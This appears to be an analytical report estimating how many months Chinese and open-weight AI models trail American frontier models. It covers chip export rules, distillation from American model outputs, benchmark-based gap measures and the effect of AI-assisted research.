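A US rule that took effect on 19 November could worsen the shortage. It requires licences for Chinese companies' use of computing power in data centres outside the United States above a threshold roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Moonshot, which rents most of its training compute abroad, reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses that access entirely. Chinese chips won't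 soon make up the shortfall if a forecast quoted in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is right. The forecast puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

### Aschenbrenner's argument about secrets

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner expected copying to become harder. He wrote that developers had until recently published their best techniques, so newcomers and open-source projects could compete by using the same ones, but that the important ideas were now becoming secret. He expected the leading companies' methods to diverge, some companies to pull ahead, and open-source projects to have much more trouble competing. For the same reason, he wanted the companies to protect their algorithmic secrets as carefully as their weights.

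This also challenges Epoch AI's point that knowledge flows in both directions. If DeepSeek publishes its methods and OpenAI does not, OpenAI can use DeepSeek's methods as well as its own, but DeepSeek can use only its own.

Anthropic's *2028* adds that such a lead could grow because a company with more compute can run more experiments and find more improvements, each of which lets it do more with the same compute. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation. Anthropic is not a neutral forecaster here, since it lobbies for both policies and would benefit commercially from them.

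By mid-2026, open models were only a few months behind the leading closed models, contrary to Aschenbrenner's prediction. He seems to have underestimated how much rivals can learn from a model's outputs. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but a rival could see from o1's results that long reasoning worked, and could collect answers from OpenAI's other models. Keeping methods secret may protect a lead better if the developer also protects its models' outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so seriously only since the second half of 2026, which is too recent to judge whether it works.

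### The measured gaps

Most estimates measure the gap by how long ago the leading models reached the follower's present level. They most often use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones on this index since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. In Epoch AI's comparison from May, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the two comparisons cover different models and years, so they don't show that the Chinese gap fell from seven months to four.

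NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November, gives the highest recent figure.

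| Estimate | Comparison and measure | Date | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, Capabilities Index | Average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, via NDTV | Chinese open-weight and closed models | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Capabilities Index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
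| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, press estimate | Late November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The nine-month figure is the least reliable, because Tom's Hardware doesn't explain the calculation behind it. It seems to describe how large the gap could become if the new restrictions work. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, written before the November rule on overseas data centres, gives a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests.

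The measured gap can depend more on the choice of test than on the date. scaling01 measured Kimi K3 just after its announcement in July. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American models on the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights agent tasks and short programming problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On FrontierMath, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old.

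Public benchmarks may also make followers look closer than they are, since developers can train models to do well on these tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results may overstate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside providers that don't always reproduce a model's full performance.

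Comparing release dates also understates the American lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk estimates that such delays add about two months to the American lead, because Chinese companies tend to release their models sooner.

### How long a follower still needs

These estimates describe the past, so they don't show how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. That depends on how fast the follower improves.

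scaling01 calculated both for Kimi K3. Its preliminary score was about 155.5, a level that American models had reached four to five months earlier. But Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview in April, and scaling01 estimates that it would score 161. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points per year. At that pace, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. The slower trend for Chinese models as a group gives March 2027, or 11 months.

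The estimate of when Moonshot would match Mythos Preview is less certain, because Mythos Preview's score is a conversion from Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. At the same pace, Moonshot would need about two months from July to reach 158 and about nine to reach 166.

### How much of the follower's progress comes from copying

IFP's estimate implies Chinese models would be about 13 months behind without distillation, roughly twice the present gap. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Economist article, also thinks the gap could almost double. ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit from following the United States is somewhat larger, since Chinese developers also gain from cheaper data, published research and perhaps stolen secrets.

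All this evidence is indirect. IFP relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its own student models, which were much smaller than today's leading Chinese models. Its prediction fits the observed gap, but this could be because errors in its estimates of the value of compute and of distillation cancel out.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. The documents don't show how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation.

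People disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that the distillation campaigns were serious but didn't fully explain the progress, and he pointed to innovations that Chinese developers have published.

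Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, told staff in July that the company would not distil other developers' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. This suggests that copying makes a real difference, although ByteDance also differs from its competitors in other ways.

Zhang's reason, as paraphrased by the Chinese outlet LatePost, was that distillation would at best keep closing the gap and that truly overtaking the leader this way would be difficult. (The Information gave a different motive, to avoid angering the White House.) His argument is convincing for a company that only copies, but a company could also copy first and then add its own research. Epoch AI accepts that catching up makes it easier to overtake later. However, time and money spent on copying can't go to the company's own research.

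### Copying a moving target

Suppose a rival can copy a model perfectly. It still needs perhaps a month to collect the outputs and, to use Epoch AI's illustrative figure, three months to train. When it finishes, it has matched a model that is four months old. If the leader improves steadily,

gap in points = leader's points per year × delay in months / 12

If a leader gains 15 points per year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month lead over a rival amounts to 5 points. If it gains 30 points per year, the same four-month lead amounts to 10 points, so the difference in what the two models can do is twice as large.

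Epoch AI's figures for 2026 fit the faster pace better. An average gap of 8 points for open-weight models and the four-month lag would mean a pace of about 24 points per year. Uneven releases could also explain the 8-point gap. If the leader releases a model 6 points better a week after the follower catches up with an old one, the gap in points grows immediately, while the lag grows by only a week.

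The rival can shorten parts of the delay, although collecting data faster doesn't shorten the training run. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A follower's own release schedule adds to the delay. A follower that copies with a four-month delay and releases a model every six months is four months behind on release day and ten months behind just before its next release, or seven months on average. With a year between releases, the average rises to ten months. If only Moonshot slowed down, the gap for China as a whole would grow by less, because several Chinese companies release models at different times.

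If the leader keeps each model private for an extra six months, a rival that only copies falls another six months behind the leader's best private model. ChinaTalk therefore argues that the United States could hold models back for safety testing without losing much of its lead. But the rival's own research limits how far the gap can grow. If that research alone would put the rival 13 months behind, the leader can't stretch the gap beyond 13 months by withholding models.

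tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a related distinction. They separate the capabilities that China develops with its own compute, talent and data from those it gets through American models, chips and training environments. If the leader slowed down, the second source would slow as well, but the first would not. The present gap in months can't show how large each part is.

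### AI-assisted research

Leading developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. If this speeds up the leader, the effect on the gap depends on whether the follower advances by copying or through its own research.

Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead and both companies gain 15 points per year. AI assistance then doubles the leader's pace to 30. The table compares where a follower would be a year later if it continued at its own pace and if it perfectly copied whatever the leader had four months earlier.

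| | At the start | After a year, follower's own pace | After a year, perfect copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in points | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Months since the leader was at the follower's level | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level | 4 | 16 | 4 |

For the follower that relies on its own research, the usual measure of the gap only doubles, from four months to eight, but the time it needs to reach the leader's present level quadruples. A follower with a published gap of eight months could therefore need much longer than eight months to reach that level.

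Perfect copying keeps the gap at four months only if the follower can keep up with larger training runs and the leader keeps releasing its new models. Both become less likely if a new model is most valuable for doing research inside the company that made it. Researchers at Chinese companies told The Economist that AI systems that build their own successors may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers don't have.

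AI assistance could also help followers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is beginning to speed up research. It cites MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied most, and are closest to the United States, in programming, which is a large part of AI research.

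A copied research agent still needs chips to run and to test its ideas. If two companies had equally good agents and devoted the same share of their compute to them, the one with a tenth of the compute could run only a tenth as many. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the leaders' benefit from running more agents was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected this to change within a few years, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.
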